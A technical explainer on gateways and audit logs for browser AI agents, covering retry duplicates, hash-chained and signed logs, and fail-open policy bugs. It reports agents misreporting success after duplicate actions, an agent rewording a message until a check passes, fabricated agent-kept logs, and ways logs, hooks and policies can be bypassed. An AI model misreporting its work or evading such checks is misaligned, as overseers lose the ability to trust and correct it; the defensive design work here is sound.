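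Most of the disagreement comes from the two systems' different purposes. NovaFabric is a recorder that people add to agents they already run, and it does not decide whether live actions may go ahead. A company would soon remove a recorder that kept stopping its agents. But a gateway already makes the agent wait for a decision, so waiting a few more milliseconds for the log to be written to disk changes little.

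Dropped entries are only one reason a log may be incomplete. In NovaFabric's own evaluation, average completeness over ten scenarios was 0.652, where 1 means it recorded every type of event each scenario should produce. It recorded every expected call to a model or an MCP tool. The shortfall came from types of event it can't capture yet, so writing the log earlier would not have helped.

In October 2026, Seyedkazemi Ardebili's *NovaFabric: A Black-Box Recorder for AI Agents* described a newer version that keeps the rule as its default but counts the entries it drops, so a reader of the record can at least see that something is missing. In the paper's description, the newer version's optional strict mode refuses only overlapping recordings, so it does not make actions wait for the log.

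### Why logging first can still buy two keyboards

Suppose the gateway restarts and finds a decision record for the keyboard order but no outcome record. The user may get two keyboards if the gateway repeats the order, or none if it doesn't. Always repeating guarantees that the action happens at least once, and never repeating guarantees that it happens at most once. Logging first can't provide both guarantees, because the log and the shop's order system are separate, and a crash can always happen after one changes and before the other does.

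The usual solution must be supported by the service that receives the request. The client attaches an idempotency key, a label it reuses whenever it repeats the same request. If the service has already handled a request with that key, it returns the earlier result and does nothing else. A payment company can then receive the same instruction five times and charge the card only once.

Janus's outbox stores such a key with each action, but the proxy does not pass the key on to the tool. The outbox delivers each action at least once, so after a crash in the middle of a release, the expense tool may receive the same claim twice without any sign that the second is a repeat.

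### Preventing repeats and finding out what happened

Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, tested how much each safeguard contributes. The study fed the same 96 responses, which two language models had given to 24 constructed tasks, into different versions of an agent's runtime. Each response proposed one of three actions: adding an alert, creating or updating a support ticket, or moving a case from one status to the next. Xu introduced ten kinds of fault, such as a crash just after an action took effect, a lost reply, or an error while saving the evidence. A separate record at the receiving service showed what had happened. Xu ran 7,513 trials on Windows and the same number on Linux.

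The full runtime writes a durable entry in what Xu calls a ledger before each action. It also sends an idempotency key that the service honours, and after a crash it checks with the service whether the action took effect. Three simpler versions had neither a ledger nor protection against repeats, and Xu made two more versions by removing part of the full runtime. The counts below were the same on both platforms and exclude trials in which Xu could not confirm the fault or the outcome.

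| Version | What Xu counted | Full runtime | Other version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the three simpler runtimes | Actions that took effect more than once | 0 of 200 | 117 of 200 |
| Full runtime without the ledger | Effects with no final entry in the ledger | 0 of 170 | 170 of 170 |
| Full runtime without the ledger | Correct recoveries without a person's help | 300 of 300 | 200 of 300 |
| Full runtime without the question to the service | Outcomes that stayed unknown after a crash | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 |

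The paper's title comes from the result in the last row. Without querying the service, the runtime still produced no repeated effects, but after every one of these crashes it could not determine whether the action had happened, even though the user's ticket would have been updated exactly once.

Xu could not confirm the lost and delayed replies in the first set of trials, so a second set tested them separately. The simpler runtimes repeated the effect in 66 of 100 trials, and the full runtime in none. They repeated it in every trial that added an alert or updated a ticket, but never when the action moved a case from one status to the next, because the service checked the case's current status and rejected the second request. An online shop can give similar protection by accident if it empties the basket after an order, since there is nothing to order when the agent clicks "Place order" again.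 However, an agent that restarts the whole task will refill the basket.

The safeguards made the runtime much slower. On Linux, it completed 41.94 actions per second, compared with 318.81 for the simplest version. On Windows, where Xu stored the data on an external USB drive, the rates were 3.00 and 20.57. Even three actions per second would be enough for one browser agent, but not for a service that runs hundreds of agents on one machine.

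The full runtime also left 75 of 100 actions unresolved when Xu made the saving of evidence fail. It saves this evidence after the action and refuses to mark the action as complete without it. (What a gateway should do when it can't write to its log at all is a separate decision.)

The thousands of trials reuse 24 tasks, so they are weaker evidence than their number suggests. The study is also a preprint by one author, who built both the runtime and the service it was tested on. Removing the ledger removed four functions at once, so the results can't show which of them mattered. The most important limit for a browser agent is that the perfect recovery rate depends on Xu's service accepting keys and allowing queries about earlier requests.

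### When a check comes too early

Even a service that answers questions can mislead an agent that asks too soon. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, proves that checking before a retry can't always prevent a duplicate. Applied to the keyboard order, the argument runs as follows:

1. The agent clicks "Place order" and gets no reply. In one case, the request was lost on the way. In the other, it is sitting in a queue at the shop, which will process it later.
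2. The agent opens the order history. It is empty in both cases, so the agent can't tell them apart.
3. An agent that always completes the task must order again in the first case, at the latest after some time T.
4. If the shop takes longer than T to process the original request, plus any delay before new orders appear in the history, the agent sees the same empty page in the second case and orders again there too.
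5. The shop then processes the original request, and the user has two keyboards.

If the shop guaranteed that it would process a request within two minutes or not at all, the agent could wait that long and then check whether the request went through, but few services state such a limit.

Li measured how often agents repeat a request in a simulation of six services, including billing, email and social media. The study ran nine models, most of them current when tested in September 2026, for a total of 25,930 runs. When a request had gone through and only the reply was lost, the six strongest models almost always checked for the result before trying again, and they repeated the action in 0.5 per cent of runs. When the service processed the request 90 seconds late, the same models produced duplicates in 56 per cent of runs, because they checked while the original request was still waiting.

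In another test, the delay varied between 40 seconds and 2 hours. Li compared four ways of handling it, using four models:

| Method | Runs with each action done exactly once | Average simulated time per run |
|---|---|---|
| The agent decides for itself | 34% | 2.8 minutes |
| Wait 5 minutes before checking and repeating | 67% | 6.1 minutes |
| Wait 1 hour before checking and repeating | 84% | 49.9 minutes |
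| Every service accepts keys, and software attaches them | 94% | 1.5 minutes |

When every service accepted the keys, the agents attached one in 98 per cent of runs even without the extra software. Most of the remaining duplicates came from agents that sent the first request without a key and the second with one, so the service could not connect the two.

### Reading the order history before retrying

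A browser agent usually can't use idempotency keys. Companies such as Stripe accept them from programs that call their payment services directly. A checkout page is made for people and has no field for a key. A gateway could add one to the request as it leaves the browser, but it would have no effect unless the shop's server checked for it. Some shops recognise repeated submissions of the same form, but the gateway can't rely on this.

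The three actions in the keyboard task therefore need different treatment after a crash. The gateway can safely save the invoice a second time, as long as the new copy replaces the old one. It can repeat the expense claim if the tool accepts a key, and otherwise it can look for the claim in the tool's list. For the order, it has to read the shop's order history, much as a person would. A cautious recovery could work like this:

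1. Before the gateway releases the click, it notes the number of the latest order in the shop's history and includes it in the decision record.
2. After a restart, it looks for decision records that have no outcome record, and blocks any new order at those shops.
3. It opens the order history and looks for a newer order with the same item, total and delivery address.
4. If there is one, it writes an outcome record with the order number, and the agent continues with the invoice.
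5. If there is none, it waits and looks again.
6. If the order still hasn't appeared, it asks the user whether to order again. A new attempt needs a new verdict, because the earlier permit was valid for one use.

The first step matters because the user may have bought the same keyboard last month, or may place the order by hand while the agent is down. Even with this step, an order the user placed by hand after the click would look the same as the agent's, so the gateway should show the user any uncertain match.

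The agent shouldn't make the decision in the last step by itself. In Li's tests with requests that went through 90 seconds late, 84 agents never repeated the request, and all but about 1 per cent of them avoided a duplicate. For actions without protection against repeats, agents produced duplicates 13 per cent of the time when they had no means of checking the result, against 28 to 31 per cent when they could check. Without a page to consult, the strongest models usually asked a human operator, who in the simulation could see what had happened. A real user can't see inside the shop's systems, but can look for a confirmation email or a pending charge on the card, or phone the shop.

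The wait matters little when the user is buying a keyboard. But concert tickets can sell out in minutes, so a user buying them might prefer to risk a duplicate purchase, and could say so in the policy beforehand.

Li also tested a fault that produces no error, in which the network delivers one request twice. The strongest models ended up with duplicates in 74 per cent of those runs, since they had no reason to suspect a problem. A gateway that checked the order history after every purchase, not only after a crash, would at least find the second keyboard while the user could still cancel it. The agent's own account can't replace that check, because across the whole study agents reported completing the task in 90 per cent of the runs in which they had duplicated an action. The outcome record should therefore contain what the gateway found on the shop's page, not what the agent reported.

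## What the audit record contains and how tampering is detected

If a charge for the keyboard appears on the user's card and the user doesn't remember ordering one, someone at the bank has to find out what the agent did, which rule allowed it and whether the shop completed the order. The agent's own account may be wrong, so the investigator depends on the log. The log has to contain enough for someone who wasn't involved to reconstruct the decision, and the investigator needs a way to tell whether anyone has changed the log since it was written.

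### The two records for the keyboard order

| Field | What a reader learns from it |
|---|---|
| User and agent | Who the agent was acting for, and which program proposed the action |
| Session | Which other entries belong to the same task |
| Action and arguments | What the agent was about to do |
| Page evidence | Where the gateway found the total, and what the page looked like |
| Policy version and matched rule | Why the policy engine gave its verdict |
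| Verdict | Whether the gateway allowed, denied or held the action |
| Approver | Who answered, if the policy required a person |
| Time | The order of events, and whether an approval was still valid |
| Outcome | What happened when the action ran |

For the keyboard order, the decision record could look like this, with shortened digests:

```json
{"type": "decision", "id": "d-118",
 "time": "2026-10-07T14:03:22Z",
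 "user": "user-17", "agent": "shopping-agent",
 "session": "keyboard-task",
 "action": "place_order", "raw_command": "click e12",
 "arguments": {"shop": "https://shop.example",
   "item": "keyboard", "quantity": 1, "currency": "USD",
   "total_cents": 4790, "deliver_to": "home address"},
 "page_evidence": {"total_read_from": "e9",
   "screenshot_digest": "a41c"},
 "latest_order_before": "K-2041",
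 "policy_version": 7,
 "matched_rule": "one order under $50 at this shop",
 "verdict": "allow", "approver": null}
```

The outcome record refers back to it:

```json
{"type": "outcome", "decision": "d-118",
 "time": "2026-10-07T14:03:29Z",
 "result": "order_placed", "order_number": "K-2398",
 "total_cents": 4790, "found_in": "order history",
 "screenshot_digest": "77be"}
```

The decision record contains both the raw command and the gateway's interpretation of it, so a reader who has the screenshot can check whether e12 was the order button. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) recommends linking each click to the screen that the agent had just read, because nobody can reload a changing page as it was. The policy version is useful only if someone has kept version 7. The record includes the approver field even though it is empty, because otherwise a reader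 couldn't tell whether nobody had approved the order or the log didn't record approvals.

Real logs can contain much less. pkg.go.dev's *policy* (2026) documents a small gate for an assistant called tomo. Its log entries contain the time, the tool and its input, the decision and the reason, any approval, and whether the session had already read untrusted content. They have no field for the user, the session, the policy version or the outcome. These entries may be enough for someone checking on their own assistant, but the bank couldn't tell from them whether the order went through.

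### Why denied actions belong in the log

A denied action changes nothing outside the agent, but it may be the only sign of an attack. In Hossen's experiment, the service rejected all 103 unauthorised requests. A log of only completed actions would have omitted them, so a reader would not have learned that the planted notes had misled the agents.

Denials also affect how an auditor interprets the agent's later actions. In their example of the emailed customer records, Nian and colleagues suppose that a person approved the email. If the log omits that a policy check had blocked an earlier version, an auditor can't tell whether the agent did its job normally or reworded the message until it passed the check.

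A useful record of a refused action includes the reason. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026) describes a design in which agents submit proposed changes to a central component, which writes exactly one log entry for each decision. When it refuses a proposal, the entry names the rule that the change would have broken. If one rule causes dozens of refusals, someone can investigate whether the agent is under attack or the rule is badly written.

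### What makes a run auditable

Nian and colleagues list five conditions for a defensible audit:

- **Action recoverability:** the log contains the actions that matter, with enough detail to reconstruct them.
- **Lifecycle coverage:** it also contains the surrounding steps, such as retries, refusals and approvals.
- **Policy checkability:** an auditor can decide from the recorded fields whether an action followed the policy.
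- **Responsibility attribution:** the auditor can trace an action back through tools and other agents to whoever started the task.
- **Evidence integrity:** the auditor can detect changes to the log.

They measure action recoverability with two numbers, because an action can appear in the log and still be impossible to reconstruct. The action coverage rate is the share of actions that appear in the log, and record fidelity is the average share of necessary fields recorded for those actions. A log that notes only "tool called" for every action would have perfect coverage and almost no fidelity. If the log has all the necessary fields for the keyboard order, half of them for the invoice, and no entry for the expense claim, coverage is 2/3 and fidelity is (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75.

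Missing fields matter most when an auditor checks whether an action complied with the policy. The auditor may find that it complied, that it violated the policy, or that the log has too little information to tell. If a rule requires approval for orders above $40 and the log has no approver field, the auditor can't tell whether any order above $40 complied, no matter how many orders are recorded in that format.

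The five conditions are a framework for audits, but Nian and colleagues have not yet audited any deployed system against all of them. They also leave organisations to decide how high each measure needs to be.

### Memory, summaries and rollbacks

In a long task, an action can depend on something that happened hours earlier. Suppose the user starts by asking for a keyboard to be delivered to the office. A hundred steps later, the conversation has become too long for the model, so the agent's software replaces the older part with a summary that omits the office. The agent then has the keyboard delivered to the user's home. A log of tool calls would include the wrong address but not the summary that led to it.

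Shah and Kathrotia want the audit record to include an entry whenever the agent acts and whenever information moves between the page, the model's input, the agent's memory and other agents.

| Event | What can go wrong | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reads a page | The page contains planted instructions | The source, a trust label, and digests of the text and screenshot |
| The software summarises the conversation | A restriction from the user disappears | The restrictions kept and dropped, and a digest of the full text |
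| The agent saves something to memory | Planted text reaches later tasks | The source, the writer and the result of any check |
| The software merges memories | A claim loses the note of who made it | The original entries and the authority behind each |
| The software returns to an earlier state | The model's server keeps data from the abandoned steps | The restored state, the server session, and effects that remain in place |
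| The agent delegates work | The second agent gets too much authority | The task, the permissions passed on and the result |

All these entries share one format with six parts:

1. the kind of event, the step and session, the time, and a digest of the previous entry;
2. who acted and with what authority, including how often the agent has already used an approval;
3. the information that went in, with an identifier, a digest and labels for trust and confidentiality;
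4. the information that came out, described in the same way;
5. the checks that ran, their results and the user's restrictions in force;
6. for actions and rollbacks, identifiers that tie the saved state of the page, conversation and memory to the session on the model's server.

Each entry identifies its inputs and outputs, so an auditor can trace a bad order back to the memory it relied on, and then to the page that supplied the text. The software around the model writes these entries, not the model.

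Shah and Kathrotia tested the format on 240 runs of their own software and introduced faults into 120 of them. Going by their percentages, they could detect 20 of the faults from a log of tool calls alone and 118 from the full records. The full records also showed the exact step where the fault began in 118 runs, but in only 58 without the input and output details. They designed the records with such faults in mind, so the result is better evidence of which fields matter than of how many faults the log would reveal in ordinary use.

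### A hash chain with three entries

The fields are of little use if someone can edit them afterwards. A hash chain makes edits detectable by including each entry's digest in the calculation of the next. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that checks agents' tool calls from a separate machine, an entry's digest is the SHA-256 digest of three things: the previous entry's digest, the entry's sequence number and its fields in a standard form. Using invented four-character digests, the gateway would build a chain as follows:

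1. It starts from an agreed value, 0000. From this value, the number 1 and the fields of the first entry, it computes 5b2e.
2. From 5b2e, the number 2 and the fields of the second entry, it computes c914.
3. From c914, the number 3 and the fields of the third entry, it computes 07fa.

| Number | Fields, shortened | Previous digest | Own digest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Decision: allow the order for $47.90 | 0000 | 5b2e |
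| 2 | Outcome: order placed | 5b2e | c914 |
| 3 | Decision: deny an upload to an unknown site | c914 | 07fa |

Suppose someone tries to hide the purchase by changing entry 2 to "order failed". A verifier recomputes the entry's digest and gets 3d60, but the entry still contains c914, so verification fails at entry 2. If the forger replaces c914 with 3d60 there, verification fails at entry 3 instead, because entry 3 still lists c914 as the previous digest. Correcting that changes entry 3's own digest to, say, e1b8.

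Once the forger has corrected every later entry, the chain is consistent again. The only remaining difference is that the log now ends in e1b8 instead of 07fa, and only someone who kept the old value can detect the change.

Nian and colleagues rank logs from least to most protected as unprotected, append-only, hash-chained, or signed. Only two of the approaches they surveyed had cryptographic protection or any other way to reveal tampering. The documentation for tomo claims that its log "cannot be quietly rewritten" because the program only appends to the file. But the documentation doesn't describe a hash chain, so anyone with permission to edit the file could probably change an old entry without leaving a trace in the log.

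### Signatures, Merkle trees and the end of the log

A digital signature prevents a forger from repairing the chain. The gateway signs the digests with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A forger without the private key can recompute the digests but can't sign them.

Signing each entry separately takes time, so Janus signs entries in groups. It combines the digests of a group in a Merkle tree. For four entries with digests a, b, c and d, the steps are:

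1. Compute one digest, ab, from a and b, and another, cd, from c and d.
2. Compute a single digest, the root, from ab and cd.
3. Sign the root, together with the number of entries and their sequence numbers.

The tree also lets the user prove that the log contains a particular entry without revealing the others. To prove that the third entry is in the log, the user gives the bank the entry and the digests d and ab. The bank computes c from the entry, cd from c and d, and the root from ab and cd, then checks the root's signature. A proof for a log of a million entries needs 20 digests.

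Signing an old log provides less protection. Nian and colleagues point out that the signature detects only changes made after signing, and someone may have altered the entries before then.

Even a signed log can lose its last entries without an obvious break, because each remaining entry still follows correctly from the one before. An early version of Janus's verifier accepted an exported log with its last groups missing. The verifier had caught every attack in its tests, but those tests only removed groups from the middle. Arslan fixed this by having the verifier check a signature over the list of groups in the export. To tell a truncated log from one that ended sooner, an auditor must either require that signature or compare the log's last digest with a copy obtained separately.

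### Verifying 100 million events

An auditor can check a Janus log offline with only a copy of the log and the public key. The verifier checks the signatures, the chain, the Merkle roots, the sequence numbers and any changes of signing key. Arslan verified a 46 GiB log of 100,000,001 events on a laptop in 254.5 seconds, or about 393,000 events per second.

A successful check proves that someone with the key signed the records and that nobody without it has since altered them, but the records can still be wrong. In one of Arslan's tests with loan applications, planted text made the model record a request for €40,000 as one for €4,000, and the log passed verification with the wrong amount in it.

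Janus's separate audit of the verdicts did not use a key at first. An outside reviewer noticed that a forger could alter the log and sign it with a different key, and the audit would still confirm every verdict. The audit now checks the signatures first if the auditor supplies the public key.

### An operator who rewrites the log

The company that runs a gateway usually holds its signing key, so it can write a false history, recompute all the digests and sign the result. Arslan states that Janus does not prevent this. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) likewise says that any log kept within the operator's own systems may reveal tampering, but its readers still have to trust the operator.

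The usual remedy is to give an outsider the latest digest before anyone has a reason to change the log. If the bank already has 07fa, the company can't later present a log ending in e1b8 as the original. In aiAuthZ, operators can fetch the latest digest and save it in a public log or in storage that doesn't allow overwriting. A timestamping service can sign the digest with the date.

*Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) uses a public blockchain, which suits disputes between organisations that don't trust each other's systems. It publishes only a 32-byte Merkle root and a pointer to the previous root, so the events stay private. With one root for every 100 events, publishing cost $2.30 per 100,000 events. The operator could still rewrite events not yet covered by a published root.

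An operator could also keep two versions of the log and show one to the user and the other to the bank. Seyedkazemi Ardebili describes a defence that NovaFabric adopts, in which several independent witnesses sign each checkpoint of the log before a reader accepts it. The operator would then need the witnesses to sign both versions.

Witnesses and blockchains cannot reveal an action that the gateway never recorded. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which a log kept by an agent's own software had 28 omissions and fabrications. The log's hash chain revealed none of them, while a log kept outside that software revealed all 28.

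The paper also gives a short proof of the limit. Suppose an agent buys one keyboard in one run, and in another run also buys a second through a route that bypasses the gateway. If the gateway's log is identical in both runs, so are the signatures, digests and witnesses' copies, and no check of these can tell the runs apart. An auditor can prove that the agent broke a rule with a single authentic entry and a complete list of what the agent was allowed to do. To show that the agent never broke a rule, the auditor needs independent records that would contain any violation, such as the shop's order history or the card statement.

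### Passwords, screenshots and personal data

A browser agent's log could contain passwords, the user's address and screenshots of their inbox, so the detail that helps an auditor would also help a thief. The tomo gate replaces values that look like credentials with a marker before it writes an entry. It does this field by field for input in JSON, the format most tools use, but leaves any other input unchanged, so a password there would end up in the log.

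Removing data before writing the record is safest, but it makes some later checks impossible. If the gateway deletes the delivery address, nobody can check whether the agent followed a rule that allows deliveries only to the user's home. The gateway could instead store a digest of the address, and in a dispute the user could supply the address for comparison. But an attacker with a list of addresses could compute the digest of each and look for a match. A keyed hash prevents this because computing it requires a secret key. Shah and Kathrotia suggest keyed hashes for identifiers, and an encrypted or restricted store for text that a reviewer must read.

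Screenshots are harder to protect because a reviewer has to see the image. Shah and Kathrotia also estimate that a thousand full screenshots take up hundreds of megabytes or more, compared with about half a megabyte for the text records. They suggest storing only part of the image, or hiding personal details before saving it. But a cropped image of the order button may leave out a warning beside it.

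Erasing data would break a chain whose digests were computed directly from that data. In aiAuthZ, each entry's digest covers the decision and a digest of the content, while the content is stored separately in encrypted form. After the retention period, the system clears the encrypted content and adds an entry recording the erasure. The chain remains valid, and an auditor can still prove that the gateway allowed an order, but can no longer read the address it went to. Janus can erase a person's data by destroying the key that decrypts it, though it can't yet remove expired records. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that detailed logs can conflict with privacy laws that require organisations to keep as little personal data as possible. They also say they have not established which protections preserve enough detail for an audit.

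### What Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk AI systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, and help monitor the system once it is on the market and in use. It specifies fields only for certain biometric systems, which must record at least when each use started and ended, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

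Article 12 does not mention hash chains, signatures or any other protection against tampering, and it sets no retention period. Arslan quotes stricter European rules for the financial sector, which require firms to protect logs "against tampering, deletion, and unauthorised access".

The general starting date for high-risk systems was originally 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, there are now two dates:

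- **2 December 2027** for stand-alone high-risk systems in fields such as biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services;
- **2 August 2028** for high-risk systems built into products that EU safety legislation covers.

Shopping is not among these fields, so Article 12 probably wouldn't apply to the keyboard agent. It would apply to a system that assesses people's creditworthiness. Most high-risk systems already on the market before the relevant date have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and deployers of such systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

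## What happens when the policy, the log or the gateway fails

A gateway can fail while the click on "Place order" is waiting because, for example, the policy file is unreadable, the policy engine doesn't answer, or the disk that holds the log is full. A gateway that fails closed then refuses the order, while one that fails open releases it unchecked. This choice is separate from the default verdict, which applies when the engine has worked and found no matching rule. A gateway that fails open will therefore release the order during a fault even if its policy's default is "deny".

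| Fault | Closed response | Open response | How an operator would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy file missing or malformed | Refuse every action until someone repairs the file | Carry on as if nobody had set a policy | Closed: every command fails. Open: perhaps a warning at start-up |
| Policy file or list empty | Deny everything, or reject the file | Treat "nothing listed" as "no restrictions" | A test action that should fail succeeds |
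| Unknown action type | Deny the action, or reject a policy that names an unknown type | Allow it, because no rule forbids it | A load error, or a count of actions that matched no rule |
| Error in a rule | Deny the action | Skip the rule and apply the others | An error stored beside the verdict |
| Policy engine too slow | Deny after a fixed wait | Release the action without a verdict | Slower responses, and decision records with no verdict |
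| Log store unreachable | Refuse actions until it returns | Act without a record | An alarm that doesn't depend on the log |
| Approver absent | Deny when the time runs out | Treat silence as consent | Expired requests, or approvals with no name |
| Gateway restart | Restore the rules and history, then accept actions | Start with neither | A restart entry that lists the rules in force |

Users soon report a gateway that fails closed because it blocks the agent's actions, but they are unlikely to notice one that fails open, since the agent appears to work normally. A gateway that fails open therefore needs its own alarm. Saltzer and Schroeder described the same pattern in faulty access rules.

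### A policy file that doesn't load

The history of agent-browser contains both responses to a broken policy file. In the source code of agent-browser 0.19.0, from March 2026, the function that loads the policy works as follows:

1. It looks for the file's location in an environment variable, and then in an older variable. If neither exists, it returns "no policy".
2. It reads the file and parses it as JSON.
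3. If either operation fails, it discards the error message and returns "no policy".

The rest of the program therefore received the same value whether the user had never wanted a policy or had one that was missing a closing bracket. A blank file also produced that value, since it isn't valid JSON.

The loader alone doesn't prove that 0.19.0 failed open, because the code that called it could have checked whether the user had named a file and, if so, stopped. But according to agent-browser's *Changelog* (2026), release 0.39.2 of 22 October made unreadable or invalid policy files deny actions "instead of continuing without the policy". Some earlier versions must therefore have continued without it, and the loader in 0.19.0 is consistent with that behaviour.

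At the time of agent-browser 0.19.0, the program was moving from a Node.js background process to one written in Rust, and the traced code belongs to the Rust version. The README for 0.19.0 describes a background process that doesn't need Node.js, but the changelog lists the older process as removed in 0.20.0, released the same day. Version 0.19.0 probably failed open when it ran the Rust process, but the evidence doesn't show what the older process did.

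By November 2026, agent-browser failed closed, according to its documentation. If the policy file is missing or invalid, every command is blocked until someone fixes the file, except `close --all`, which can still shut down the background process. This exception matters because an operator should be able to stop the agent even when all other commands are blocked.

### A policy that loads but allows too much

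A valid file can cause trouble as well. Suppose a user of version 0.19.0 wants to start from nothing and writes this policy:

```json
{"default": "deny", "allow": []}
```

The agent then proposes an upload. The checking function in agent-browser 0.19.0 handles it in five steps:

1. The policy has no deny list, so the function moves on.
2. It has no list of actions that need confirmation, so the function moves on again.
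3. It has an allow list, so the function enters the branch for allow lists. That branch denies an unlisted action only if the list has at least one entry, and this list has none.
4. The code that applies the default sits in an alternative branch, which runs only if the policy has no allow list at all. The function skips it.
5. The function reaches its last line, which returns "allow".

The user asked for everything to be denied, and the function would have allowed everything. Small differences in the file change the result for the same upload:

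| Policy | Verdict of the 0.19.0 function on an upload |
|---|---|
| `{"default": "deny"}` | Deny |
| `{"allow": ["click"]}` | Deny |
| `{"default": "deny", "allow": ["click"]}` | Deny |
| `{"default": "deny", "allow": []}` | Allow |
| `{"default": "dney", "allow": ["click"]}` | Allow |
| `{"default": "allow", "deny": ["Upload"]}` | Allow |
| `{}` | Allow |

The fifth policy has a typo in its default, and the function treats any default other than "deny" as permission. The sixth has a capital letter in the action's name, and the function matches names exactly.

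In the November documentation, an empty allow list falls back to the default, so the user's policy would now deny the upload. This correction does not appear in the changelog entries from 0.16.0 to 0.42.0, so it is unclear which release introduced it.

An empty list can mean either "allow nothing" or "no restriction set", so agent-browser returns an error if the user supplies the option for its separate list of allowed domains without naming a domain. Users who want unrestricted browsing have to leave the option out.

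The program can also ignore a correct policy because it is in the wrong file. It automatically loads a settings file from the current project's folder, but it ignores any policy settings there and prints a warning, so that a downloaded project can't bring its own rules. A user who sets the policy there and misses the warning therefore has no policy. The setting belongs in the user's home folder or in a file that the user names explicitly.

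### Unknown action types

A loader can catch many of these mistakes by checking names against a fixed list. Sigil's *Policy Schema Reference* describes another browser tool that, when loading a policy, converts action names to lower case and rejects any it doesn't know. NVIDIA (2026) says that NemoClaw, its software for restricting OpenClaw agents, also validates the policy before the agent starts, so that a malformed policy causes a visible error.

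The tomo gate, documented on pkg.go.dev, instead asks for approval each time if the user misspells a verdict in the settings, such as "alow" for "allow". The assistant keeps working, and the user can tell from the repeated requests that something is wrong.

Upgrading the agent can also introduce unknown action types. In September 2026, agent-browser added experimental support for calling tools that a web page provides, and in November it added saved flows, which record a browser task and replay its requests. A policy written that spring could not have named either feature. A policy that lists only forbidden actions lets a new kind of action through unless the program places it in a category the policy already denies, while one that lists permitted actions blocks it until someone approves it.

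### Errors inside a rule

A rule can load correctly and still fail on a particular action. Open Policy Agent, an open-source policy engine, leaves a rule undefined, with no value, when its conditions aren't met. By default, it also treats an error in a built-in function as undefined and continues with the rest of the policy.

If the gateway passes on the keyboard's total as the text "$479.00" and the policy tries to convert it to a number, the dollar sign makes the conversion fail. A rule that denies expensive orders then doesn't stop this one, just as when the gateway finds no total. The policy's author can make permission false by default. The gateway must also treat a missing result as a refusal, because the engine's HTTP reply omits the result when it is undefined.

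Cedar, a policy language developed at Amazon, has a similar weakness. If one policy causes an error, Cedar skips it and decides from the others. Cedar still denies the action when no permission applies, but if the skipped policy forbade the order, a broader permission can let the order through. The advantage of skipping is that one team's broken policy doesn't stop everyone else's work. Cedar returns the errors along with the verdict, so a stricter gateway can refuse any action whose evaluation produced one. Cedar also has a validator that checks policies against a declared data format before deployment and catches references to fields that don't exist.

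### When the policy engine doesn't answer

If the engine runs as a separate service, the gateway needs a time limit for the engine's reply and a rule for what to do if none arrives in time. Two widely used systems make this an explicit setting.

Kubernetes, which runs software across groups of servers, can send a change to an outside service called an admission webhook for approval. If the webhook returns an error or takes too long, its failure policy determines what happens: "Fail" rejects the change and "Ignore" lets it through. The current version of the interface defaults to "Fail" and a ten-second limit, whereas the earlier beta version defaulted to "Ignore". Under "Fail", a webhook that runs on the same servers it guards can, when it is down, block the change that would restart it, so operators exempt it from its own check.

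Envoy, a network proxy, can check each request with an external authorisation service. If that service is unreachable, Envoy refuses the request unless the operator has enabled an option to let it through. Another option adds a header to requests let through this way, to show the receiving application that they were not checked. A browser gateway that fails open could similarly mark unchecked actions in its decision records.

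Coding agents let users run a script, called a hook, before a tool call. In the 2025 releases of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a hook blocked the call by ending with exit code 2. Most other error codes produced a warning, and the call went ahead. A script that crashes usually ends with code 1, so a hook written to block dangerous commands would let them run if a bug made it crash. The hook's author could avoid this by catching every error and ending with code 2.

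### When the log can't store the record

A gateway that writes its decision record before an action runs needs a rule for when the write fails. In Muruaga's proposed design, the rule is "no evidence trail means no execution". The policy engine admits an action only if it meets six conditions. For the fifth, called evidence commitment, the engine checks that it can reach the evidence store, and it denies the action if it can't. The gateway then commits a record of the action, the decision and the policy version before execution.

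The gateway has to check that the store is reachable, wait for confirmation that it has saved the record, and deny the action if the write fails. The confirmation is necessary because a reachable store can still be unable to save anything, for example when its disk is full. Muruaga's tests included an attempt to act without leaving evidence, which the implementation blocked.

During an outage, the gateway can't store records of refusals either. If a planted instruction made the agent try forbidden actions during that hour, the main log would not show them. The gateway therefore needs a small local file for refusals and an alarm that uses another channel. The rule also can't undo an action that has already run. If the gateway saves the decision record but fails to save the outcome record, the shop already has the order, and the gateway can only stop further actions and look up the result later.

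The tomo gate makes the opposite choice. Its documentation on pkg.go.dev calls it a "fail-closed gate", but that describes only how it handles permissions. It ignores errors in writing the log so that a logging problem never stops the assistant, and it runs without a log if the developer doesn't supply one. That may suit someone who uses the log out of curiosity, but a company that has to explain a purchase to a bank would find the record missing after the kind of incident that causes disputes.

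Muruaga's design generally denies an action if the authority for it is missing, ambiguous or unverifiable, but it makes an exception when the statement of the task's purpose is missing. The sixth condition compares each action with that statement. If nobody has supplied one, the engine checks only the other five conditions, so an operator who forgets it gets a weaker check and no refusal that would reveal the omission.

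### When nobody answers

Refusing an action when the approver doesn't answer in time is safe, but it leaves some tasks unfinished. Muruaga's figures suggest how many. Agents in the study were tested on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, travel and messaging tasks that contain planted attacks. When a simulated person approved the actions that met every other requirement, the agents completed 8.6 percentage points fewer tasks than without any checks. When the system denied every action that needed approval, they completed 13.9 points fewer, so about five tasks in a hundred depended on somebody answering.

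A company can reduce this loss by naming a second approver. The gateway could also save the expired request so that the user can resume it later, but the gateway would first have to read the page again and get a new verdict.

### What a restart can erase

Restarts are routine. Since July 2026, the background process of agent-browser has by default shut down after an hour without commands, with exceptions such as when a browser window is visible and a person may be using it. The next command starts the process again. If the restrictions existed only in the earlier process, the agent would be unrestricted after the restart.

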